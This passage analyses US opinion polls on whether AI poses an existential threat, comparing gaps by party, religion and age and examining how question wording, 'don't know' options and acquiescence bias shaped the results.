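AIPI had reason to want its polls to show a small party gap as well as a high level of concern. It planned to use polling to "pressure lawmakers to take action", and it is easier to persuade Congress to back a cause that has support in both parties. Its director, Daniel Colson, presented the results as a rare consensus "at a time when nearly every issue is polarized". That interest could have shaped which questions AIPI asked and which results it put first. It is less likely to have altered the party figures, since YouGov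 conducted the interviews and found an equally small gap in its own June poll.

In one careless error, the release's opening gives the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83 percent. The list of findings gives it as 86 percent, which matches the sum of the detailed answers.

### The disagreement over age

Republicans are older than Democrats on average, so age matters when comparing the parties. If older people worry more about AI, age could explain part of any Republican lead in worry. If younger people worry more, the age difference would reduce any Republican lead and might hide it.

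The 2023 polls differed on whether older or younger adults were more worried about AI. In the Monmouth University Poll, 61 percent of people aged 55 and over were worried about the threat to human existence, compared with 55 percent of those aged 35 to 54 and 46 percent of those under 35. In YouGov's April polling, however, younger adults were more concerned. Rethink Priorities also found that older respondents were less inclined to think extinction from AI was at all likely.

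Monmouth's age difference could be due to chance. The poll included only 138 people under 35, and the 15-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups has a margin of error of about 16 points. The steady rise across three age groups makes chance less plausible, but this poll alone cannot rule it out.

Other results suggest that the answer depends on what a pollster measures. In Morning Consult's poll, 63 percent of people under 35 and 64 percent of those 65 and over were concerned, but 41 percent of the older group were very concerned, compared with 32 percent of the younger. When YouGov asked about the extinction statement in June, 31 percent of people 65 and over strongly agreed, compared with 17 percent of people under 30. Older people may feel more strongly about the danger, while younger people may find it easier to imagine AI becoming that powerful. Rethink Priorities found that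 older adults were considerably more sceptical that AI would ever become more intelligent than people.

The way pollsters reach people may also affect the results. An older person on an online panel is probably more comfortable with technology than one who answers a landline. Where Rethink Priorities found a difference by internet use, people who seldom used the internet tended to be more concerned about AI. Online polls could therefore understate worry among older people, although the researchers' estimates hardly changed when they adjusted for internet use.

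For the party gap, the effect is probably small in either direction. Suppose that 45 percent of Republicans but 37 percent of Democrats are 55 or over, that 22 and 30 percent are under 35, and that the rest are in between. If people of the same age worried equally whatever their party, Monmouth's age figures would produce this result:

Republicans: 0.45 × 61 + 0.33 × 55 + 0.22 × 46 ≈ 55.7 percent worried

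Democrats: 0.37 × 61 + 0.33 × 55 + 0.30 × 46 ≈ 54.5 percent worried

Age alone would put Republicans about 1 point ahead of Democrats in concern, or about 1 point behind if the age pattern were reversed but equally strong. Weighting the whole sample by age does not remove this effect, because Republicans in the weighted sample are still older on average than Democrats, as they are in the population. But the age difference between the parties is far too small to explain a gap of 8 points.

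### The party gaps compared

The table shows the gaps in percentage points. A positive gap means a larger share of people on the Republican or conservative side gave the answer. The margins of error for Morning Consult assume a design effect of 1.5, and the margin for AIPI assumes 350 voters in each party.

| Poll | Answer | Groups compared | Shares | Gap | Margin | Differs from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
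| Morning Consult, April | Concerned about an existential threat | Republicans and Democrats | 64% and 66% | −2 | 5.8 | No |
| | Very concerned | Republicans and Democrats | 38% and 38% | 0 | 5.9 | No |
| | Concerned | Trump and Biden voters | 65% and 64% | +1 | 5.8 | No |
| | Existing AI "definitely" could pose a threat | Conservatives and liberals | 30% and 21% | +9 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Rethink Priorities, April | AI is the likeliest cause of extinction | Republicans and Democrats | 6% and 3% | +3 | Group sizes not given | Unclear |
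| Reuters/Ipsos, May | AI may risk the future of humankind | Republicans and Democrats | 67% and 59% | +8 | 3.8 | Yes |
| YouGov, June | Extinction risk should be a global priority | Republicans and Democrats | 54% and 55% | −1 | 6.6 | No |
| | Same | Trump and Biden voters | 56% and 61% | −5 | 6.0 | No |
| AIPI/YouGov, July | Concerned about a threat to human existence | Republicans and Democrats | 78% and 75% | +3 | 6.7 | No |

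Only two of these gaps clearly differ from zero, and one is between conservatives and liberals, not between the parties. A gap smaller than its margin of error does not prove the parties agreed. AIPI's result, for example, is compatible with either a Republican lead of 9 points or a Democratic lead of 3, so it does not contradict the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

The party gaps found by Morning Consult and Ipsos differ by almost 10 points, and the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points. Sampling error alone is a poor explanation, so the two polls must differ in some other way, such as their questions, panels or dates.

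A rough average of the party gaps from Morning Consult, YouGov and AIPI, with more weight on the more precise polls, is almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 3.7 points. The three questions differ too much for the average to measure any single attitude, but it is consistent with a Republican lead of 2 or 3 points and hardly consistent with a lead of 8.

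## Were evangelicals and other religious Americans more worried?

The two polls from 2023 with published figures on religion gave different results for evangelicals. Reuters reported that evangelicals were 8 points more likely than other Christians to agree strongly that AI could put the future of humankind at risk. In Morning Consult's poll a month earlier, evangelicals were no more concerned about an existential threat than other Christians. People with no religion were much less likely than Christians to be very concerned in that poll.

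### Evangelicals in Morning Consult's poll

The crosstabs in Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) divide respondents by religious affiliation and, separately, into evangelicals and non-evangelicals. The table shows, in percent, how concerned each group was that AI would pose an existential threat to humans. It leaves out 235 people of non-Christian faiths, whose answers elsewhere in the poll were unusual.

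| Group | People | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Unconcerned | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelicals | 560 | 36 | 28 | 22 | 14 |
| Non-evangelicals | 714 | 40 | 28 | 20 | 11 |
| All Christians | 962 | 38 | 27 | 23 | 12 |
| "Something else" | 339 | 40 | 29 | 17 | 14 |
| Agnostic or nothing in particular | 577 | 24 | 30 | 29 | 17 |
| Atheists | 90 | 25 | 21 | 38 | 16 |
| All adults | 2,203 | 35 | 28 | 24 | 13 |

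Evangelicals and non-evangelicals add up to 1,274 people, so Morning Consult did not classify everyone this way. That total exceeds the number of Christians, so at least 312 of the 1,274 came from another category. Most of them probably chose "something else" as their religion, an answer that may attract people who think of themselves simply as Christian. The "non-evangelicals" are therefore roughly the other Christians in the sample, the comparison group Reuters named.

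Evangelicals were 4 points less likely than non-evangelicals to be very concerned. With the design effect of 1.5 assumed earlier for this poll, the margin of error on that gap is:

margin on the gap = 1.96 × √[ (0.36 × 0.64)/560 + (0.40 × 0.60)/714 ] × √1.5 ≈ 0.066

The gap between evangelicals and non-evangelicals is smaller than its margin of error of 6.6 points, so the poll does not show that evangelicals were less concerned. But it makes an evangelical lead of more than 2 or 3 points unlikely. The result is similar when the two levels of concern are combined, with 63 percent of evangelicals and 68 percent of non-evangelicals concerned and a margin of error of 6.4 points on the difference.

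Evangelicals led on one answer. When Morning Consult asked whether existing AI tools could pose an existential threat, 27 percent of evangelicals answered "definitely", compared with 24 percent of non-evangelicals. That gap is well within its 5.9-point margin of error. Adding those who answered "probably" puts non-evangelicals ahead, 66 percent to 61 percent.

Thirteen percent of evangelicals said that existing tools could definitely not pose such a threat, compared with 8 percent of non-evangelicals. Evangelicals were also more likely to be very unconcerned (12 percent to 5 percent). Both gaps are larger than their margins of error, which are about 4 points each. With so many comparisons, a few gaps of this size could arise by chance, but they suggest that some evangelicals emphatically dismissed the danger.

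The Reuters figure covers only strong agreement. A group that tends to give emphatic answers can have the highest share of both "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" responses. Reuters did not report how many evangelicals strongly disagreed.

### Can both polls be right?

The answer depends on which Morning Consult question better matches the Reuters/Ipsos statement. If the Ipsos sample had the same proportions of evangelicals and other Christians as Morning Consult's, it would have included about 1,120 evangelicals and 1,430 other Christians, and the margin of error on the 8-point gap would be about 4.3 points.

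Evangelicals were 8 points more likely to strongly agree in the Reuters/Ipsos poll but 4 points less likely to be very concerned in Morning Consult's. Those gaps differ by 12 points, with a margin of error of about 7.9 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the disagreement. Evangelicals were also 3 points more likely to answer "definitely", which is easier to reconcile with the Reuters/Ipsos gap because the 5-point difference is within its margin of error of about 7.3 points.

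"Definitely" is arguably the closer match, because Ipsos also asked people to judge a claim about what AI could do. If so, evangelicals, like conservatives in the same poll, may have been slightly more certain of the danger without being more concerned about it. But the evidence that evangelicals were more certain comes mainly from one figure in a news story.

### Christians and people with no religion

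Morning Consult's poll shows a much clearer difference between Christians and people with no religion. Among the 667 respondents who were atheist, agnostic or nothing in particular, 24 percent were very concerned about an existential threat, compared with 38 percent of Christians. The 14-point gap is well outside its margin of error of 5.5 points.

Christians and people with no religion differed almost entirely in the share who were strongly concerned, while about equal shares were somewhat concerned. Beliefs about existing AI tools showed a similar pattern. Twenty-six percent of Christians and 14 percent of people with no religion thought these tools could definitely pose an existential threat, but the shares answering "probably" were only about 4 points apart.

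Atheists seem to have been the least concerned group, but the sample included only 90 of them. Forty-seven percent were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 66 percent of Christians, and the margin of error on that 19-point gap is about 13 points. The result is good evidence that atheists were less concerned than Christians, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Most of the people counted here as having no religion were agnostic or "nothing in particular", and some of them may believe in God without belonging to a church.

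People with no religion were more likely than Christians to have no opinion, which explains a little of the gap in overall concern. Among those who gave an opinion, 74 percent of Christians and 63 percent of people with no religion were concerned. Lack of information probably doesn't explain the rest of the gap, since 59 percent of Christians and 55 percent of people with no religion had heard a lot or some about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task a human can).

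Age and party could also contribute. Christians are older on average than people with no religion, and 41 percent of respondents aged 65 and over were very concerned, compared with 32 percent of those under 35. But even if every Christian had been 65 or over and every person with no religion under 35, this would have produced a gap of only 9 points. Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to be very concerned, at 38 percent, compared with 29 percent of independents. If every Christian had been a Democrat or Republican and every person with no religion an independent, the gap would again have been only 9 points.

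The real groups were far less lopsided, so neither trait alone can explain the 14-point gap unless it affected Christians differently from other people. Several traits together might explain more of it. Morning Consult did not break down its religious results by age or party, so readers cannot check this.

The gap extended beyond existential threats. This table shows the percentage of each group that was very or somewhat concerned about other aspects of AI. The "singularity" is the point at which artificial general intelligence exceeds human intelligence.

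| Subject of concern | Evangelicals | Non-evangelicals | All Christians | No religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI posing an existential threat | 63 | 68 | 66 | 53 |
| AI achieving artificial general intelligence | 58 | 65 | 63 | 50 |
| AI achieving the singularity | 59 | 63 | 63 | 48 |
| The current state of AI | 60 | 58 | 60 | 48 |
| The future of AI innovation | 63 | 67 | 67 | 57 |

In Morning Consult's poll, Christians were 10 to 16 points more concerned than people with no religion on every question, more than the margin of error of about 6 points. The gaps between evangelicals and non-evangelicals were all within their margins of error, although the gap on artificial general intelligence came very close to exceeding it. Christians seem to have been more uneasy about AI as a whole. This resembles the party gaps in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, where Republicans gave more negative answers about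 both AI in general and the future of humankind.

Morning Consult's figures come closer than the Reuters figures to supporting the claim in Business Insider that Christians were among the Americans most concerned about AI. But people who gave their religion as "something else" were at least as concerned as those counted as Christian.

### Which groups did Reuters compare?

The Reuters story, as reproduced by Daily Maverick, gives the 24 percent figure for "non-Evangelical Christians". The figure might instead cover everyone in the sample who was not evangelical, including atheists and people of other faiths. A reporter could easily assume that a column headed "non-evangelical" covered only Christians.

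The overall result fits this second possibility. Across the whole sample, 26 percent strongly agreed. If a quarter of respondents were evangelical, as in Morning Consult's poll, and the other three-quarters agreed strongly at a rate of 24 percent, the average would be:

0.25 × 32 + 0.75 × 24 = 26 percent

The match is suggestive, but it does not settle the matter, because the literal reading can produce the same total. Suppose that evangelicals were 25 percent of the sample, other Christians 32 percent and everyone else 43 percent. If x is the percentage of everyone else who strongly agreed, then:

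0.25 × 32 + 0.32 × 24 + 0.43 × x = 26, which gives x = 24

The literal reading therefore requires people outside Christianity to have strongly agreed about as often as non-evangelical Christians did. Allowing for rounding, their share could be anywhere from about 22 to 26 percent. That is possible but would be surprising, because Morning Consult found that people with no religion were much less likely than Christians to hold strong views about the danger.

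This makes the wider comparison seem somewhat more likely, but it is still an inference, because Ipsos did not include religion in its topline and the proportions come from a different poll.

If Reuters did compare evangelicals with everyone else, evangelicals' lead over other Christians was probably smaller than 8 points. For example, 27 percent of other Christians and 22 percent of non-Christians might have strongly agreed, for an average of about 24 percent. Evangelicals would then be only 5 points ahead of other Christians, and the published gap would partly reflect a difference between Christians and non-Christians.

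It would also agree better with Morning Consult's poll, in which 27 percent of evangelicals thought that existing tools could definitely pose an existential threat, compared with 21 percent of everyone else. The 6-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of 5.1 points. The wider comparison makes no difference on concern, however, since 36 percent of evangelicals and 35 percent of everyone else were very concerned.

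### How much of the evangelical gap could party explain?

Evangelicals are more likely than other Americans to be Republicans, and Republicans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were more likely than Democrats to agree strongly. Party could therefore explain some of the evangelical gap. The topline allows a rough test of this, since it reports that 29 percent of Republicans, 25 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of independents agreed strongly.

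The test assumes that these rates hold within each religious group, so that an evangelical Republican is as likely to agree strongly as any other Republican. Party would then produce the largest gap if every evangelical were a Republican and no one in the comparison group was. Even then, 29 percent of evangelicals and 24 or 25 percent of the others would agree strongly, a gap of 4 or 5 points. Reuters reported a gap of 8 points, which party alone could not produce under this assumption.

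A more realistic mix produces much less. Suppose that evangelicals were 60 percent Republican, 33 percent Democratic and 7 percent independent, and that the comparison group was 30, 50 and 20 percent:

Evangelicals: 0.60 × 29 + 0.33 × 25 + 0.07 × 24 ≈ 27.3 percent

Comparison group: 0.30 × 29 + 0.50 × 25 + 0.20 × 24 = 26.0 percent

Party would then account for a little over 1 of the 8 points. The mix is a guess, but the result does not depend much on it because similar shares of each party strongly agreed. Moving another 10 percent of evangelicals from the Democrats to the Republicans would add only 0.4 points.

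The assumption could be wrong if evangelical Republicans were especially likely to agree strongly, perhaps because they are more conservative than other Republicans or follow different media. Politics would then explain more of the gap than this calculation allows. Only a table combining religion and party, or the answers of individual respondents, could separate the effects of the two.

Religion might also explain some of the party gap. If 40 percent of Republicans and 18 percent of Democrats were evangelical, and 32 percent of evangelicals and 24 percent of everyone else in each party strongly agreed, strong agreement would be about 1.8 points higher among Republicans, nearly half of the actual 4-point gap. This assumes the evangelical gap is real and equally large in both parties. The same calculation can't be done for the 8-point party gap on total agreement because Reuters did not report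 total agreement by religion.

In Morning Consult's poll, party affiliation is very unlikely to have hidden greater concern among evangelicals than among other Christians, because Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to be very concerned. Independents were less concerned, but they could have cancelled out an 8-point evangelical lead only if they were much more common among evangelicals than among other Christians.

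### Studies that account for other traits

Researchers with access to individual answers can use regression to estimate how much two groups differ after allowing for other traits such as age, education and party. They have done this for religion with two American surveys, one from before the 2023 polls and one from after. Both surveys cover attitudes to AI in general, so they give only indirect evidence about concern over existential threats.

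Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018, well before ChatGPT. According to the executive summary of their report, 12 percent thought high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad" for humanity and might lead to human extinction. Zhang and Dafoe used the term for machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person.

In Appendix C of the report, Zhang and Dafoe examine who supported the development of AI. People with no religious affiliation were more supportive than otherwise similar Christians by 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread). This difference is small, slightly less than the 0.20 between Democrats and Republicans and about half the effect of programming experience, but with a standard error of 0.05, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

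Being a born-again Christian made no detectable difference to support for AI development (an estimated 0.04 standard deviations lower, with a standard error of 0.06). Morning Consult's poll found the same division five years later, between Christians and people with no religion rather than between born-again and other Christians. The two surveys measured different attitudes, since a person can support AI development while fearing where it might lead, but the similarity makes it less likely that the 2023 pattern was an accident of one sample.

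Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 adults from an opt-in panel in May 2024. Respondents rated how religious they were from 1 to 7 instead of saying which religious group they belonged to. They also rated, on another seven-point scale, their concern about eight possible results of AI, none of them about human extinction. The eight included fake images in an election, scam phone calls, robots caring for the elderly and robots becoming conscious.

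More religious people were more concerned. Average concern rose by 0.08 with each step up the religiosity scale, so a very religious person would score about half a point higher than someone not at all religious. By comparison, women scored 0.27 higher than men with similar traits. Being a Republican or a Democrat made almost no difference once Palm and colleagues controlled for religiosity and the other traits.

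However, religious people were no less supportive of AI development and no more likely to think that its risks outweighed its benefits. The model may understate the role of religion because it also controls for trust in science and for the belief that scientists should understand the problems of AI before releasing more of it. If religion affects people's views of AI partly through those attitudes, the estimate for religiosity leaves that part out. Zhang and Dafoe did not control for such attitudes, which may be one reason why they found a difference in support and Palm and colleagues did not.

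Research outside opinion polling is also mixed. Palm and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kozak and Fel, which found that strongly religious Polish university students were more prone to fear AI. They also cite a 2023 study by Karataş and Cutright, which found that thinking about God made people more willing to accept recommendations from AI systems.

### Polls of Christians since 2023

No poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published results by religion on concern about human extinction or an existential threat from AI. Later polls of religious Americans asked about AI in general, or about its effects on churches and faith. Many came from organisations that serve Christians.

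The American Bible Society surveyed 2,506 adults in January 2024 and found that practising Christians were more sceptical of AI than the public as a whole, according to Christian Today's *Practising Christians more sceptical of artificial intelligence* (2024). In an earlier survey of 1,500 adults by Barna, a company that studies religion in America, most Christians disagreed that AI is good for the church, as Christian Today's *Most Christians think AI isn't good for the Church* reports.

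By November 2025, Barna was finding a more favourable attitude. Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* is based on an online survey of 1,514 adults and a separate survey of 442 Protestant pastors in December. Barna generally counts people as practising Christians if they say their faith is very important to them and have attended church in the past month. The results, in percent, were:

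| Statement about AI | Practising Christians | All adults | Pastors |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a threat | 57 | 57 | 72 |
| It is making the world a better place | 62 | 53 | 55 |
| It is improving my life | 66 | 53 | 59 |

Practising Christians were as likely as all adults to call AI a threat. Since all adults includes them, the share among everyone else must also have been about 57 percent. This does not directly contradict Morning Consult's result. Barna did not specify what AI might threaten, so respondents could have been thinking of jobs, privacy or the church. Barna's comparison group also includes many Christians who rarely attend services, whom Morning Consult counted with other Christians.

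Barna also sorted respondents by whether they saw high or low opportunity and high or low risk in AI. Nineteen percent of practising Christians saw both high opportunity and high risk, compared with 10 percent of non-practising Christians and 7 percent of people with no faith. Daniel Copeland, Barna's vice president of research, took this as a sign that the sense of AI as "both promising and problematic" deepens with religious engagement. But these figures do not show that practising Christians saw more risk, because they exclude people who saw high risk and low opportunity, and practising Christians were more hopeful about AI to begin with.

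How often people use AI may affect the comparison. In Baptist Standard's *Barna Research suggests more Christians are adopting AI*, 44 percent of practising Christians said they used AI often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 31 percent of all adults. In the survey by Palm and colleagues, people who used tools such as ChatGPT more often were less concerned. If the same holds for Barna's respondents, practising Christians might be more worried were it not for their frequent use. That is uncertain, though, because in Morning Consult's 2023 poll, 70 percent of weekly AI users were concerned about an existential threat, compared with 60 percent of people who did not use AI.

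Seventy-two percent of pastors called AI a threat, 15 points more than practising Christians. That gap is larger than any Barna found between practising Christians and the public. Pastors may be thinking of their own work or their responsibility for other people's faith. They are also a small and distinctive group, so their answers are weak evidence of what evangelicals in general believe.

Christians express more concern than other adults when asked about religion itself. Barna found that 83 percent of practising Christians were concerned that AI would misinterpret scripture, compared with 74 percent of all adults and 94 percent of pastors. Nearly two in three practising Christians were concerned that AI would begin to act as a replacement for God. Believers can take these dangers seriously without expecting AI to threaten humanity's survival.

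Lifeway Research, which is part of a Southern Baptist publisher, asked 1,200 Protestant churchgoers in September 2025 whether they were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. Sixty-one percent were, according to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity*. In Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people with evangelical beliefs were more likely to be concerned (67 percent) than those without (55 percent).

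The overall figure of 61 percent is halfway between the two groups' figures, which implies that each group was about half the sample. With 600 people in each group and a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error on the 12-point gap would be about 6.7 points, so the difference is probably real. Lifeway Research also sorted people by their beliefs, which identifies a more doctrinally committed group than asking whether they call themselves evangelical. Concern also varied by denomination. It was 64 percent among Presbyterian and Reformed churchgoers and 62 percent among Baptists, but only 48 percent among Methodists.

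## How did the wording and design of the questions shape the answers?

Question wording strongly affected how many people seemed worried about AI in 2023. Depending on the poll, between 46 and 76 percent of respondents gave an answer that a reporter could describe as fear of an existential threat from AI. There is much less evidence that wording created Republicans' higher level of concern in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. The gap between evangelicals and other Christians in that poll is more doubtful, because it depends on one emphatic answer and a small number of careless respondents could have produced all of it.

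### Severity and certainty

| Poll | What respondents judged | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January | AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race" | Worried | 55% |
| YouGov, 3 April | The possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | Concerned | 46% |
| Morning Consult, April | AI posing an existential threat to humans | Concerned | 63% |
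| Reuters/Ipsos, May | AI's effects "could be so harmful that it may risk the future of humankind" | Agree | 61% |
| AIPI/YouGov, July | AI as a threat to the existence of the human race | Concerned | 76% |

The lowest figure comes from the bluntest description, "the end of the human race," which rules out milder readings that other descriptions allow. A threat to humanity may never be carried out, and "the future of humankind" could suffer from mass unemployment or the loss of political freedom as well as from extinction. But the polls also differed in their dates, samples and answer scales, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the description.

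The choice between "could" and "will" should also affect answers, but that effect is hard to isolate in the Reuters/Ipsos poll because it used each verb with a different outcome. More respondents agreed that AI "will" have consequences beyond people's control (67 percent) than that it "could" put humankind's future at risk, presumably because the first outcome is milder. To measure the effect of the verb, a pollster would have to use both verbs with the same outcome and randomly assign respondents to one version.

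In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to agree with both statements, by 8 points on the "could" version and 5 points on the "will" version. The softer verb therefore did not hide a party gap, as it might have if both parties thought the disaster possible but one was more certain of it.

A stricter question can also shrink the gap between two groups even if the difference in their worry stays the same. Suppose worry follows a bell curve within each party, and people say yes if their worry exceeds some threshold. Based on the Reuters/Ipsos figures of 67 percent for Republicans and 59 percent for Democrats, the average Republican would then be about 0.21 standard deviations more worried than the average Democrat. If the question were so strict that only 9 percent of people said yes, that same difference would mean about 11 percent of Republicans and 7 percent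 of Democrats saying yes, a gap of 3 or 4 points.

The overall share of worried answers cannot explain why other polls found no Republican lead. About half to two-thirds of respondents gave the worried answer in Morning Consult's April poll and YouGov's June poll. At those levels, the same underlying difference in concern between the parties would again have produced a gap of about 8 points.

### Agreement, worry and likelihood

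How worried people seem about AI can depend on the question they are asked. On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked the same 2,407 adults several kinds of question. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2023) estimated that 59 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, yet 68 percent worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. Asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, half gave about 15 percent or more.

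A person can hold all three views at once. People can agree that something is a priority without giving anything up, and few spend their days worrying about an event they think has a 15 percent chance of happening by the end of the century.

The percentages are also a poor summary of what people believe. The most common answer was about 1 percent, and 13 percent of people said there was no chance, but a minority gave figures high enough to raise the mean to 26 percent. In April, Rethink Priorities offered verbal options and asked about shorter periods, and an estimated 66 percent thought extinction "not at all likely". AI Impacts notes that two surveys on extinction by 2100 produced medians of 1 and 15 percent, and argues that people's true estimates must be much lower than 15 percent because they rate several other risks as bigger.

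An even larger effect appeared in a survey of 912 college graduates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduces the report that covers this survey and a 2022 forecasting tournament. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 2 percent. The researchers later asked the same people to fill in the X in "1-in-X" after reading examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

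The researchers changed both the format and the examples, so either could have caused the drop. Asking for a percentage nudges people toward numbers between 1 and 99, while a list of very rare events suggests the answer should be very small. In either case, a party gap in average probabilities could come from a few people in one party choosing 50 or 90 percent, so comparing medians would be safer.

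Changing "agree" to "support" made little difference. In the June survey, 58 percent supported the extinction statement and 59 percent agreed with it, although more people were neutral when asked whether they supported it (18 percent, compared with 12 percent). Elsey and Moss varied which version came first and whether the favourable answers were at the top or bottom of the list.

Questions about concern and likelihood can get different answers for religious reasons. In an April YouGov poll, 62 percent thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42 percent were concerned about it. Believers may expect such an end without dreading it. Evangelicals could therefore differ from other people when asked what will happen but answer similarly when asked how concerned they are.

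A pollster can avoid both scales by asking people to rank threats. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* counts people as aware of the risk if they place AI among the top three extinction threats. It warns that a top-three ranking "might correspond to wildly different assessments" of likelihood, and that people may know the arguments about AI but think other threats are more likely. A party gap in rankings also depends partly on how each party's supporters view the other threats, as it does with Rethink Priorities' question about the most likely cause of extinction.

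### Room for "don't know"

Two polls in early June asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, but they gave uncertain people different ways to answer. YouGov offered "not sure", which 27 percent chose, while 55 percent agreed and 18 percent disagreed. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 12 percent took a neutral position, 59 percent agreed and 26 percent disagreed. Disagreement was 8 points higher than in the YouGov poll, and agreement only 4 points higher. The samples also differed, but the comparison suggests that many undecided people lean toward disagreeing when they have to choose.

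Morning Consult asked the same respondents one question with a "no opinion" option and one without a "don't know" option. When asked whether existing AI tools could pose an existential threat, with no "don't know" option, 61 percent said yes and 39 percent said no. When asked about their concern, with "no opinion" allowed, 63 percent were concerned, 24 percent were unconcerned and 13 percent had no opinion. The worried share was almost the same on both questions, but the share giving the opposite answer was much lower on the second.

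A "no opinion" option can even reverse a gap when one group uses it more than another. In Morning Consult's poll, 64 percent of men and 61 percent of women were concerned about an existential threat, but 17 percent of women and 9 percent of men had no opinion. Among people with an opinion, women were more concerned, by 74 to 71 percent. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, but larger gaps could reverse in the same way.

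It could not have had that effect on the party gaps, because Republicans and Democrats said "don't know" about equally often in both the Reuters/Ipsos and Morning Consult polls. Reuters did not publish how often evangelicals said "don't know".

When people are forced to answer, their guesses can also create party gaps. *Measurement Gap* gives the example of a Republican who dislikes Democrats and so says that unemployment rose under President Biden, without knowing whether it did. The paper cites an analysis of 180 media polls, fewer than 9 percent of which offered an explicit "don't know" or "not sure". Those polls tested political knowledge, where people can often base a guess on party loyalty. In the spring of 2023, party loyalty was less of a guide to whether AI might end humanity.

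### Readiness to agree

The easiest way to measure acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, is to give a random half of respondents a claim and the other half its opposite. Without this bias, the share accepting the claim should match the share rejecting its opposite.

*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* re-examines experiments published in 2023 in which Hill and Roberts used this method on rumours and political facts. In one case, 64 percent agreed that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new Clinton emails shortly before the 2016 election. When the statement was reversed, only 22 percent gave answers that implied the same belief. On some questions, the party gap was half as large with the reversed wording. Very conservative and very liberal people showed more acquiescence bias than people with weaker ideological views.

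Those results make the agree/disagree format a plausible cause of the party gap in any poll that uses it and finds one. The history of the experiments also shows that not every group difference can be trusted. Hill and Roberts (2025) corrected an error involving 14 respondents whose missing education data the survey vendor had coded as −3105. After the correction, the most educated people seemed the most prone to agree, the opposite of what decades of research would predict. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* tested this in August 2025 with two panels. The average bias was about 12 points on the kind of panel that Hill and Roberts had used and 5 points on a better one, where education made no difference. The paper attributes the pattern to inattentive and fraudulent respondents.

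The effect also appears outside politics. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales* compared agree/disagree answers with answers on a scale on which people described themselves. On half of the positively worded items, such as "I consider myself a leader", average scores were measurably lower on the self-description scale.

A simple model shows how much acquiescence it would take to create the gaps in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. If a share *a* of a group agrees with anything and a share *t* of the rest sincerely agrees, then:

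observed agreement = a + (1 − a) × t

Suppose that 55 percent of the sincere respondents in both parties agreed that AI could put humankind's future at risk. To produce the published figures of 59 percent for Democrats and 67 percent for Republicans, about 9 percent of Democrats would have had to agree whatever the statement said, and about 27 percent of Republicans, three times the Democratic share.

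It would take less acquiescence to explain the gap between evangelicals and other Christians. If 20 percent of sincere respondents in both groups strongly agreed, the published figures of 32 percent for evangelicals and 24 percent for other Christians would require 15 percent of evangelicals and 5 percent of other Christians to strongly agree with any statement. Acquiescence raises the total more when few people sincerely hold the view, because more of those who agree with anything would otherwise have answered differently.

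Ipsos did not reverse any of its AI statements, but the same questionnaire allows a rough test with two nearly opposite statements about the debt ceiling. The first was that Congress should refuse to raise it without a deal to cut spending, and the second was that Congress should raise it without conditions. Among Democrats, 42 percent agreed with the first and 68 percent with the second. Among Republicans, 69 percent agreed with the first and 39 percent with the second. These shares add up to 110 percent for Democrats and 108 percent for Republicans, so at least 10 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans must have agreed with both statements, give or take a point for rounding.

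The statements are not perfect opposites, and each included a reason or condition that people might have liked. Still, the answers to them do not suggest that Republicans were much more willing than Democrats to agree with statements in general. Other answers don't suggest this either. In the same set as the statement on humankind, Democrats were 13 points more likely than Republicans to agree that companies replacing workers with AI should pay a penalty. Republicans were also less concerned than Democrats about gun violence (57 percent versus 79 percent), so they did not express more concern about everything. Acquiescence probably raised the 61 percent total, but it is a weak explanation for the party gap.

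No such check is possible for evangelicals, because the topline has no figures by religion.

### YouGov's second attempt

The first YouGov poll on extinction drew criticism in the press and on social media. Before the question about concern, respondents had answered one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". The question about concern also seemed to assume that AI could end the human race. YouGov responded with a differently designed survey of 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April.

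It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause in AI development to after the questions on extinction. It began by asking how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or one million years, and how concerned people were about that happening from any cause. It then presented AI as one of nine possible causes. Respondents first judged whether AI was likely to end humanity, and those who called it impossible skipped the question about concern.

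The result hardly changed. Eighteen percent were very concerned and 28 percent somewhat concerned, the same 46 percent total as in the first poll. Ten percent said it was impossible for AI to end the human race. About 51 percent of those who answered the question about concern were therefore concerned.

The near-identical totals are good but not conclusive evidence that the earlier questions and the missing "impossible" option did not produce the 46 percent, because YouGov changed several things at once. Listing AI with eight other threats could have raised concern by making people think of disaster, while removing the alarming text could have lowered it by the same amount.

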